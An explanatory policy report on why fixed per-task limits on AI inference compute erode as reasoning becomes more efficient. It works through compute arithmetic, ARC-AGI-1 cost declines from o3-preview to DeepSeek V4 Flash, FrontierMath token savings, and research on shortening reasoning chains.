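# How gains in reasoning efficiency erode fixed limits on inference compute per task

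## What a per-task inference limit is and how it goes out of date

A per-task inference limit is a rule that applies once an AI system uses more than a set amount of computation on one task. The rule may forbid the run or impose duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the system for dangerous abilities. In both cases, the amount of computation is a proxy for what the system can do with it, which is harder to measure. The proxy works only while a given ability requires about the same amount of computation, and that amount has been falling. Unless the law is updated, a limit that matched an ability when a legislature set it can end up far above the computation that ability requires.

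### Computation at the point of use

Developers first train a language model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output) on very large amounts of text. Running the trained model is called inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute. The usual unit for both training and inference compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It does a full pass of calculation for every token it writes, so the compute needed for an answer grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

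This became a matter for regulators when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Before giving its answer, a reasoning model writes a reasoning chain, intermediate text in which it breaks the problem into steps and can correct its own mistakes. When OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model of this type, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a difficult mathematics exam rose with the compute spent on each problem. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that a non-reasoning model of similar scale would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model on three science and mathematics benchmarks (fixed test sets). Inference compute can also go into search, which means producing several candidate answers to one problem and then choosing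 among them or combining them.

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew the consequence for regulation. Most compute rules look at how much computation went into training a model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that a user can buy at deployment some of the capability that formerly had to come from training. He offered a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten:

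effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference performs close to the level of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). The 0.7 is uncertain. Estimates in the studies he relied on range from half an order of magnitude of pre-training to a whole one for each tenfold increase in inference, so the same model could match one trained with anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Even the low end is ten times the training threshold in the EU AI Act.

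The main doubt about this arithmetic is whether a model can use so much extra inference. Ord pointed out that many techniques plateau, and that a GPT-4-class model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he also cited OpenAI's demonstration of o3, in which performance had not levelled off at 10,000 times the compute used by the company's smallest reasoning model. His revised version in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) is more guarded. The February text used "derail" to describe the effect of inference scaling on governance by training thresholds. The October text uses "potentially undermine" and adds that gains often flatten after a few orders of magnitude.

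Later evidence supports the weaker version. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when a search technique repeatedly combined its answers. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These are selected successes on test sets, probably on tasks where a solution can be checked, which is where Ord observed that extra inference helps most.

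A limit should apply to each task rather than to a company's total because a user can concentrate inference, spending a thousand times the normal amount on one hard problem and the normal amount on everything else. More pre-training, by contrast, makes every later use of a model more expensive. In his October version, Ord points out that someone who wants high performance on only a few tasks, such as acquiring information for a chemical or biological weapon, never has to pay for it at scale. He also thought a threshold that includes inference would be harder to administer than a training threshold, which identifies dangerous models, because it depends on how somebody uses the model.

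### What existing rules count

No per-task inference limit seems to be in force. Ansari's survey *Beyond Training* (September 2026) reviewed the main compute thresholds and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Britain's emerging, non-statutory approach uses comparable figures.

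Newer American texts define their subject in the same way. California's SB 53, in the wording that Counsel Stack reproduces, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act gives the same figure, again for training and later modification. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was still reworking the bill in the autumn to add, among other things, disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

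The nearest thing to a per-task rule is a proposal by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi, a researcher at the French institute Inria. *The Inference Gap*, his poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that matched the reported performance of o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU figure. He proposes an "inference budget declaration", in which providers would state the largest reasoning budget a customer can configure for one call to the model. Auditors would check the declaration using signed technical specifications and audit-grade logs. Under a companion reform, developers would run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum budget.

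The declaration sets no threshold that triggers any action, so it is a disclosure duty on which a limit could later be based. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges gaps in its coverage. It works where a provider controls the machines, while open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need a statement in their documentation instead. It does not cover distillation, the training of a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the poster, a single task for an AI agent can also involve hundreds of model calls, so a ceiling on each call would not limit the total compute used for the task.

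Other measures from the second half of 2026 concern inference but limit different quantities. To slow research, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring AI companies to devote at least a set share of their compute, for instance 70%, to inference for outside customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have companies log every workload in GPU-hours, including inference, so that they can disclose how they divide their compute. A US export rule of 16 November requires a licence before a data centre abroad can give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, as ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains. The rule limits capacity, and a customer may use all of it on one problem or spread it over thousands. Anthony Aguirre's proposed international cap on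 inference also limits a rate rather than the compute used per task. As of early December 2026, no known law or bill limited inference compute per task.

Commercial providers restrict how fast customers can use their models, and Ansari counts these rate limits among the tools that a regulator could take over. He reports that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while its highest standard tier allows 4,000 requests and up to ten million tokens. Such limits slow a caller down, but they do not cap the total compute that a caller who is willing to wait can use on a task.

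### Compute per task as a product of three factors

The compute that a system spends on one task is, to a first approximation, a product:

compute per task = number of samples × tokens per sample × FLOP per token

A sample is one complete attempt at the task, including the reasoning chain. A common assumption for the last factor is two FLOP per active parameter per token, because each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Only active parameters are counted because many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token.

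A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. It attempts a hard problem 100 times, writes 50,000 tokens per attempt and submits the best answer, which takes 100 × 50,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁸ FLOP in total. The table shows how that total changes if developers can get equally good answers with one of the three factors cut to a quarter, and then with all three cut to a quarter.

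| Change | Samples | Tokens per sample | FLOP per token | FLOP per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Better search | 25 | 50,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Shorter reasoning chains | 100 | 12,500 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Distillation into a smaller model | 100 | 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| All of these together | 25 | 12,500 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

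Each improvement alone saves a factor of four, and together they multiply to save a factor of 64. In practice, an improvement in one factor can make another worse. Better search mainly reduces the number of samples, but a method that refines an answer over several rounds may lengthen each attempt. Distillation mainly reduces the FLOP per token, but the smaller model may then need more attempts or longer chains to match the larger one. For example, the four-billion-parameter Qwen model that Goemans and colleagues describe uses very little compute per token but many more tokens. A limit in FLOP applies to the product of these factors, while a limit in tokens would not count any of the compute that distillation saves per token.

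The formula leaves out some computation, and the largest omission is often reading the input. Suppose the problem comes with 200,000 tokens of documents. The example model uses 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to read them once, which adds little to the 10¹⁸ it uses for writing. If it rereads them for each of its 100 attempts, reading takes 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than all the writing. Providers avoid this by caching, which means storing the processed input and reusing it. The same task therefore takes about 1.04 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with caching and 5 × 10¹⁸ without it. If a statute did not specify how to treat cached input, that nearly fivefold difference would depend on the provider's engineering. The formula also ignores any separate model that grades the attempts, as well as attention, the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

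A regulator could see part of this. Ansari examined four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) and found that they all count input, output, reasoning and cached tokens for each request, so the middle factor is already on record. The number of samples is visible as long as the attempts come from one account and someone can tell that they belong to one task. FLOP per token is the hardest to determine, because none of the four reports which parts of a model were active for a request. Caparelli Piochi's declaration would cover only the middle factor.

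### Caps, triggers and erosion

Suppose a legislature sets a limit of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, half the compute the example task needs at the start. The limit erodes when the compute needed for an ability it was meant to cover falls below it. Any single row of improvements in the table is enough to cause this. With all of them, the task needs about one thirty-second of the limit. The consequences depend on what the limit is used for.

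If the limit is a cap, it forbids any run that uses more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Once efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for the ability the cap was meant to block to below that line, using the ability is legal again. The regulator has no paperwork showing the change, because nobody files anything for runs below the line. The cap still forbids everything above it, including abilities newer than the one the legislature had in mind and long, ordinary jobs such as overhauling a large codebase.

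A trigger lets a run go ahead but attaches duties to it. As efficiency improves, the runs of concern fall below the trigger and drop out of the reports, while long, ordinary jobs continue to exceed it. The number of filings can therefore stay steady or even rise as they become less useful. However, setting a trigger low only adds paperwork, whereas a low cap stops work. A regulator can therefore set a trigger well below the compute the ability now requires, so that it still covers the runs of concern after some years of progress.

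If the compute needed for a task falls by a factor *r* each year, a limit set *m* times below the compute needed today lasts ln *m* / ln *r* years. Ansari estimates that training compute falls by roughly a factor of three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a twofold margin lasts under eight months and a hundredfold margin a little over four years. The margin may well disappear faster for inference, because Ansari holds that the cost of inference for a given capability is falling faster than that of training. He cites other work for this and doesn't measure it himself. The direct evidence comes from price records of benchmark runs, such as the one kept at MIT.

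He concludes from this that any mechanism that recognises highly capable inference only by its compute signature, meaning the amount and pattern of computation it uses, will erode as algorithms improve, and that one calibrated to today's signature "will be circumventable tomorrow". He is extending an argument about training from his companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which treats falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules of this kind. The step from training to inference looks sound, since it requires only that one of the three factors keep shrinking for the same quality of answer.

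Distillation adds a problem that the FLOP count does not show. Once an ability fits into a model small enough to run on a consumer's own machine, the provider can no longer meter the run, and Ansari sees no shared way to monitor it there. The word "alone" in his claim seems to leave room for a limit that triggers a direct test of what the system can do. But such a limit would still use the compute figure to decide which runs to test, so it would miss the efficient ones.

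## The falling cost of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles since OpenAI's o3-preview

ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, has one of the most detailed public records of how efficiency gains erode fixed compute limits. In December 2024, an OpenAI model scored 87.5% using about 57 million tokens per puzzle. By July 2026, a Chinese model with 13 billion active parameters scored slightly higher for two cents per puzzle. The cost figures are enough to show that a compute limit that blocked the first run would have failed within about a year, but they are a poor guide to how far the compute itself fell.

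### The test of December 2024

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. Two people attempted the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best score by a language model rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

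The breakthrough in that title came from an unreleased version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which ARC Prize calls o3-preview. ARC Prize tested it on 400 public tasks and on 100 "semi-private" ones, which it keeps unpublished so that it can check for overfitting (success that depends on having seen the test material). At OpenAI's direction it used two settings, which differed in the number of samples per task. The results on the semi-private tasks were:

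| Samples per task | Score | Tokens for all 100 tasks | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 57 million | $4,560 |

Dividing the token totals by 100 gives the tokens per task, and dividing again by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings. Of the three factors that make up compute per task, OpenAI had therefore raised only the number of samples. This 171-fold increase roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% of tasks to 12.5%. The time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so most of the samples must have run in parallel.

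OpenAI did not explain how the system got from 1,024 attempts to an answer. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searches through possible reasoning chains while a second model evaluates them. If that is right, the published token counts may leave out the evaluator's work, in which case the true compute was higher than 57 million tokens' worth.

### From $4,560 to two cents

No released system seems to have matched 87.5% until November 2025, when a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored exactly that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists its cost as about $44 per task, a provisional estimate based on the price of another model, Gemini 3 Pro. A month later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize's announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, put the improvement over o3-preview at about 390-fold in one year.

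Costs fell much further in 2026. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google's next model reached 98% for $0.52 per task. V4 Flash 0731, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, later scored 89.0% for $0.02 per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026).

| System | Date | Score | Cost per task | Times cheaper than o3-preview |
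|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | November 2025 | 87.5% | $44.26 (provisional) | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | 390 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 (reported) | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 230,000 |

The last factor could be anywhere from 180,000 to 300,000, because ARC Prize gives the cost to the nearest cent. On 100 tasks, chance alone gives a score near 87.5% a standard error of about three percentage points, so o3-preview, GPT-5.2 Pro and V4 Flash are best treated as equals. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored clearly higher, so matching 87.5% with a model of its generation would probably have cost less than 52 cents.

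In December 2024, ARC Prize noted that it could pay a person about $5 to solve one of these tasks. The 1,024-sample run cost roughly 900 times that amount per task, while V4 Flash costs 1/250 of what the person would be paid.

Some new models cost more than the ones they replace. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) calls competitive with earlier leaders "though at slightly higher cost". This does not affect the erosion of compute limits, which depends on the cheapest system that reaches a given score. Once DeepSeek scores 89% for two cents, someone who wants to stay under a limit can ignore the more expensive models.

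### A limit of 10 million tokens

Suppose a regulator in December 2024 regards the 87.5% run as the first sign of a worrying ability and sets a limit of 10 million tokens per task. The limit looks sensible, because that run uses 5.7 times the limit while the six-sample run uses only a thirtieth of it.

A limit of 10 million tokens per task would have been a weak barrier even when o3-preview was announced. At 56,000 tokens per sample, it would have allowed about 180 samples. ARC Prize published scores for only two sample counts. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the sample count, 180 samples would have scored 83% or 84%, about four percentage points below the higher published score.

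For later systems, dividing the cost of a task by the list price of an output token gives a rough count of output tokens. This slightly overstates the count because it treats the whole cost as output, but the puzzles are short, so reading them adds little to the cost.

GPT-5.2 Pro's token use is hard to estimate from its price. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the price as $168 per million output tokens, which implies about 69,000 tokens per puzzle. The ordinary version of GPT-5.2 costs $14 per million, and OpenAI has not disclosed what the twelvefold premium pays for. The Pro version may make several hidden attempts and bill the customer for one. If hidden attempts account for the entire premium, the true count is about 830,000 tokens per puzzle.

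For V4 Flash, *DeepSeek V4 Flash jumps up a tier in overall intelligence* (2026), from the same company, gives a price of $0.28 per million output tokens. Two cents buys about 71,000 tokens at that price, but because the two-cent figure is rounded, the number could be anywhere from 54,000 to 89,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52 cents would buy 1.9 million tokens at DeepSeek's price. Google charges more, so this is an upper bound, and the real number is probably far smaller.

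| System | Assumed price per million output tokens | Estimated tokens per task | Estimated factor below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, as billed | $168 | 69,000 | 140 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, with hidden attempts | $14 | 830,000 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | more than $0.28 | under 1.9 million | more than 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | $0.28 | 71,000 | 140 |

On any of these estimates the limit had failed by December 2025, a year after the regulator set it, and it had probably failed a month earlier. Gemini 3 Deep Think's $44.26 pays for fewer than 10 million tokens at any price above $4.43 per million, which would have been a low price for a leading model at the time. For eleven months no released system appears to have reached 87.5%, and then two did so within a few weeks, one of them using at most a twelfth of the limit. A regulator who waited for token use to fall gradually towards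 the limit would have had little warning.

To catch V4 Flash, the limit would have to be below about 70,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of what o3-preview used in its cheaper setting. But GPT-5.2 can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single response, so one long answer to a harmless question could exceed that limit.

The estimates also indicate that most of the saving in tokens came from better-trained models needing far fewer attempts. A single o3-preview attempt took about 56,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro, judging by its bill, and V4 Flash both seem to need only slightly more than that to do what took o3-preview 1,024 attempts.

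From GPT-5.2 Pro to V4 Flash, by contrast, billed tokens per puzzle hardly changed. The cost fell almost 600-fold because each token became about 600 times cheaper. This second fall would not show up under a limit measured in tokens. It would show up under a limit measured in FLOP only to the extent that the lower price reflects less computation.

### How much of the fall is compute

The fall in cost between o3-preview and V4 Flash splits into two parts:

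230,000 ≈ 800 (fewer tokens) × 290 (cheaper tokens)

Only the first part is certainly a saving in compute. A token can become cheaper because the model is smaller, but also because of newer chips, fuller servers or a thinner profit margin. When OpenAI cut the prices of its Terra and Luna models in the summer of 2026, the cost of running them on a benchmark fell even if each token took as much computation as before.

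For V4 Flash, a FLOP estimate is possible. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gives its size as 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. At two FLOP per active parameter, 71,000 tokens take about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o3-preview, so the other side of the comparison has to be a range of assumptions:

| Assumed active parameters of o3-preview | FLOP per task, 1,024 samples | Estimated fall in FLOP to V4 Flash |
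|---|---|---|
| 13 billion (same as V4 Flash) | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 800-fold |
| 100 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 6,000-fold |
| 500 billion | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 31,000-fold |

The fall in price almost certainly overstates the fall in compute, probably by a factor of ten or more. For compute to have fallen as far as the price, o3-preview would have needed about 3.7 trillion active parameters. That is more than twice the total size of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which Willison (2026) puts at 1.7 trillion parameters in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

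The limit still fails, because its margin was a factor of 5.7 and even the lowest estimate in the table is a factor of 800. Writing the limit in FLOP would have widened the gap, because a smaller model also uses fewer FLOP per token. A regulator who assumed 100 billion active parameters would have converted 10 million tokens to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. V4 Flash passes with about 1,100 times fewer FLOP than that, compared with 140 times fewer tokens than the token limit.

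The starting price of $4,560 is an estimate. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, so ARC Prize borrowed prices from other OpenAI models. It adopted the price of o1-pro in March 2025 and switched in December 2025 to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. One row of its table, for the six-sample run on the public tasks, still shows $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. The token counts are the same at either price, but at the older one the 1,024-sample run comes to about $34,000 per task, and GPT-5.2 Pro is almost 3,000 times cheaper instead of 390 times. The six-sample run comes to about $200 per task at the older price, which is the figure given in a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

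The repricing also affects whether the six-sample run qualifies for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which admits only runs that cost less than $10,000. The run took first place there in December 2024, but at the o1-pro price it would have cost about $20,000 on the 100 semi-private tasks and been ineligible. A legal limit in dollars would have the same defect, since a company could bring a run under the limit by lowering its prices.

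Cost per task is a better guide to changes in compute when the price per token stays the same. The forum post lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.49 per task. Google kept the price per token unchanged for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports, and the new model reached 98% for $0.52. The two models must therefore have used a similar number of tokens, while the failure rate fell from 25% to about 2%. Google has not disclosed the size of either model, but if they are the same size, this is a large gain in ability at almost constant compute.

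ARC Prize's *Results* lists Qwen3.8-27B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, at exactly 87.5%. The list gives no token counts or costs, but the model's size is enough for a rough estimate of compute. A model with 27 billion parameters uses at most 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so even 10 million tokens would take about a quarter of the regulator's limit of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Willison runs the model on his laptop, where no provider can meter it.

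### Whether the puzzles are typical

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not determine how much of the score came from practice on this type of puzzle. Such training could distort the measured fall in cost in either direction. It should have lowered the starting cost, which would make the later fall look smaller. But developers have since had good reason to train on similar puzzles, and most disclose little about their training data. If they did train on them, part of the fall reflects familiarity with one format and would not carry over to tasks that developers had not trained for.

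Developers also optimise for the test outside the model. The company Poetiq reported scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2. In The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, an observer objects that the approach is specific to ARC-AGI and may not transfer to real tasks.

Cheap specialised methods were already doing well before the record began. When ARC Prize announced the o3-preview result, it mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its fixed-budget contest could already score 81% on a separate private set. General-purpose models were a more expensive way to solve these puzzles in 2024, so the $4,560 may overstate what a determined user had to spend to get close to 87.5%.

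Models are also close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1. In ARC Prize's list, ten entries since June 2026 share a score of 98.5%, higher than either of the two human testers. Costs may well have fallen unusually fast on a benchmark that every large developer has mastered, and a regulator would care more about tasks that are still hard for models.

ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grid format but is much harder, provides a partial check on this trend. ARC Prize expected o3 to score under 30% on it even with high compute. In December 2025, the ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 per task. Less than eight months later, V4 Flash scored 61.4% for $0.04 per task, almost fifty times cheaper. Costs therefore kept falling on harder puzzles of the same kind.

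It is less clear whether the fall in cost extends to different kinds of problem. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent in unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to learn the rules by acting. Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, matches o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but scores 2.11% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Several of the largest models now exceed 97% on both benchmarks.

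Nobody has published an ARC-AGI-3 score for o3-preview, so the low scores of the smaller, newer models don't show whether they lack a general ability that it had. They may have copied one skill and not the general ability behind it, in which case a limit aimed at general ability would last longer than the puzzles suggest. But if o3-preview would also have scored close to zero, the low scores are no evidence that what it could do in 2024 still takes a large amount of compute.

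## Shorter reasoning chains: the same FrontierMath score with fewer tokens

In April 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini, set to high effort, used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score at low effort with 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.2. The comparison comes from *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

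The article is a reply to Toby Ord, who had argued that reinforcement learning (training by reward) helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so users pay for its gains again at every use. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but objects that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. Both can be true, since a leading model may write ever longer chains on new problems while later models write shorter ones on old problems. Fixed limits erode because of these shorter chains.

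Expert mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. Two facts make the match at 27% less reliable. OpenAI made both models, funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, after both runs, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and the corrections might have changed the two scores by different amounts.

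### The same saving in tokens, dollars and FLOP

Epoch AI gives token totals for the whole test. If they cover the roughly 290 unpublished problems in the main set at the time, o4-mini wrote about 148,000 tokens per problem and GPT-5.2 about 17,000. At list prices, GPT-5.2's output would cost $0.24 per problem ($14 per million tokens), and o4-mini's would cost three times as much.

Suppose a regulator in April 2025 sets a per-task limit at half of what o4-mini uses. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o4-mini or GPT-5.2, so the FLOP rows below assume 10 billion active parameters for o4-mini and three different sizes for GPT-5.2.

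| Unit of the limit | o4-mini | Limit | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 148,000 | 74,000 | 17,000 | 4.3 times below |
| Dollars | $0.72 | $0.36 | $0.24 | 1.5 times below |
| FLOP, if GPT-5.2 has 10 billion active parameters | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.3 times below |
| FLOP, if it has 30 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 times below |
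| FLOP, if it has 100 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 times above |

The token limit fails whatever the size of GPT-5.2, but a FLOP limit would still work if GPT-5.2 is more than 4.3 times as large as o4-mini. Its higher price per token is only weak evidence that it is larger. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a FLOP limit probably failed by more than a token limit, so neither unit is always the safer choice.

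Epoch AI's current rules for FrontierMath require the model to submit an answer after 660,000 tokens and end the session for each task at one million, counting both input and output. The model may also run Python code, but the computation this uses does not count toward the limit. A law with the same wording would let a user move work from the reasoning chain into programs.

Token limits also restrict some developers' models more than others. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open-weight models use 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. Open-weight models would therefore reach a token limit sooner, even where each of their tokens takes little computation.

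### Rewarding short answers

Reasoning chains are long partly because nothing in ordinary training discourages length. Developers reward a model for a correct final answer, so a correct solution of 50 tokens earns as much as one of 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, changed the reward to:

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

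The mean and standard deviation cover the model's correct answers to the same problem, so a correct answer does not lose reward merely because a hard problem needs a long solution. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty strength α is below 1, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

Take α = 0.4 and three attempts at one problem. Two are correct, with 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, which gives a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others:

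| Attempt | Reward | Average of the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.89 | 0.35 | +0.54 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 0.71 | 0.45 | +0.26 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

Training makes attempts with a positive difference more likely. Here both correct solutions become more likely, and the shorter one gains about twice as much. If the model never fails on the problem, only the two correct attempts remain, and the differences become +0.18 and −0.18, so the longer solution becomes less likely. Training therefore favors brevity most strongly on problems the model already solves reliably.

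Arora and Zanette applied this to a seven-billion-parameter model for just 100 training steps. The trained model used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH set, it used 30% fewer tokens and lost about 1% in accuracy. On AIME 2024, a demanding competition for secondary-school students, it used 16% fewer tokens and scored slightly higher than before.

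A cruder length penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a test on a one-billion-parameter model that deducted 0.005 from the reward for every token, so a correct answer of 200 tokens earned nothing. Average length on GSM8K fell from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes such losses to poor optimisation rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. Its own penalty simply cuts answers off at a set length, but it also makes several fixes to the rest of the training. It reports over 70% shorter output with better accuracy than earlier methods.

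Shortening reasoning chains can even raise accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained small models under matched conditions with length penalties of different strengths. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of one model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length, but the most common answer among many samples kept becoming more accurate as chains grew longer. A user who takes a majority vote over many attempts may therefore still prefer long chains, and would then save less compute per task than the single-answer figures suggest.

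### Training on the shortest correct solutions

Developers can also shorten reasoning chains without changing the reward. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers each training question several times, and the developer then trains it on its own shortest correct answer. Picking the shortest answer to each question separately keeps hard problems, which need longer solutions, in the training data.

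In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) used a version of this on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters. In each of two rounds, the model made four attempts at each of about 3,000 problems. Lorup kept the two shortest correct attempts for each problem, added a small share of answers the model wrote after reading all four attempts, and trained the model on this set. On 8,983 new problems, the retrained model used 34% fewer tokens than the original and scored 82.0%, compared with the original's 82.2%.

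Most of the removed reasoning was checking. Lorup interrupted the original model every 2,048 tokens and made it answer immediately to find the point after which its answer no longer changed. On his two main test sets, 54% and 64% of the reasoning came after that point. Stopping each chain there would preserve every answer with 35% to 44% of the tokens, but finding the point requires seeing the whole chain.

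If o4-mini's reasoning chains on FrontierMath contained a similar share of surplus tokens, perfect trimming would have reduced its total from 43 million tokens to between 15 and 19 million. GPT-5.2 used 5 million. In that case, a large part of the fall must have come from GPT-5.2 being a stronger model that needs less reasoning to reach the answer.

A developer cannot repeat this saving indefinitely. When Lorup tried the method on Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose reasoning chains were already much shorter, it cut tokens by only 1% to 4%. Companies have also been removing unneeded reasoning from their own products. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less verbose between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but gives no figure.

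### Stopping when the answer is stable

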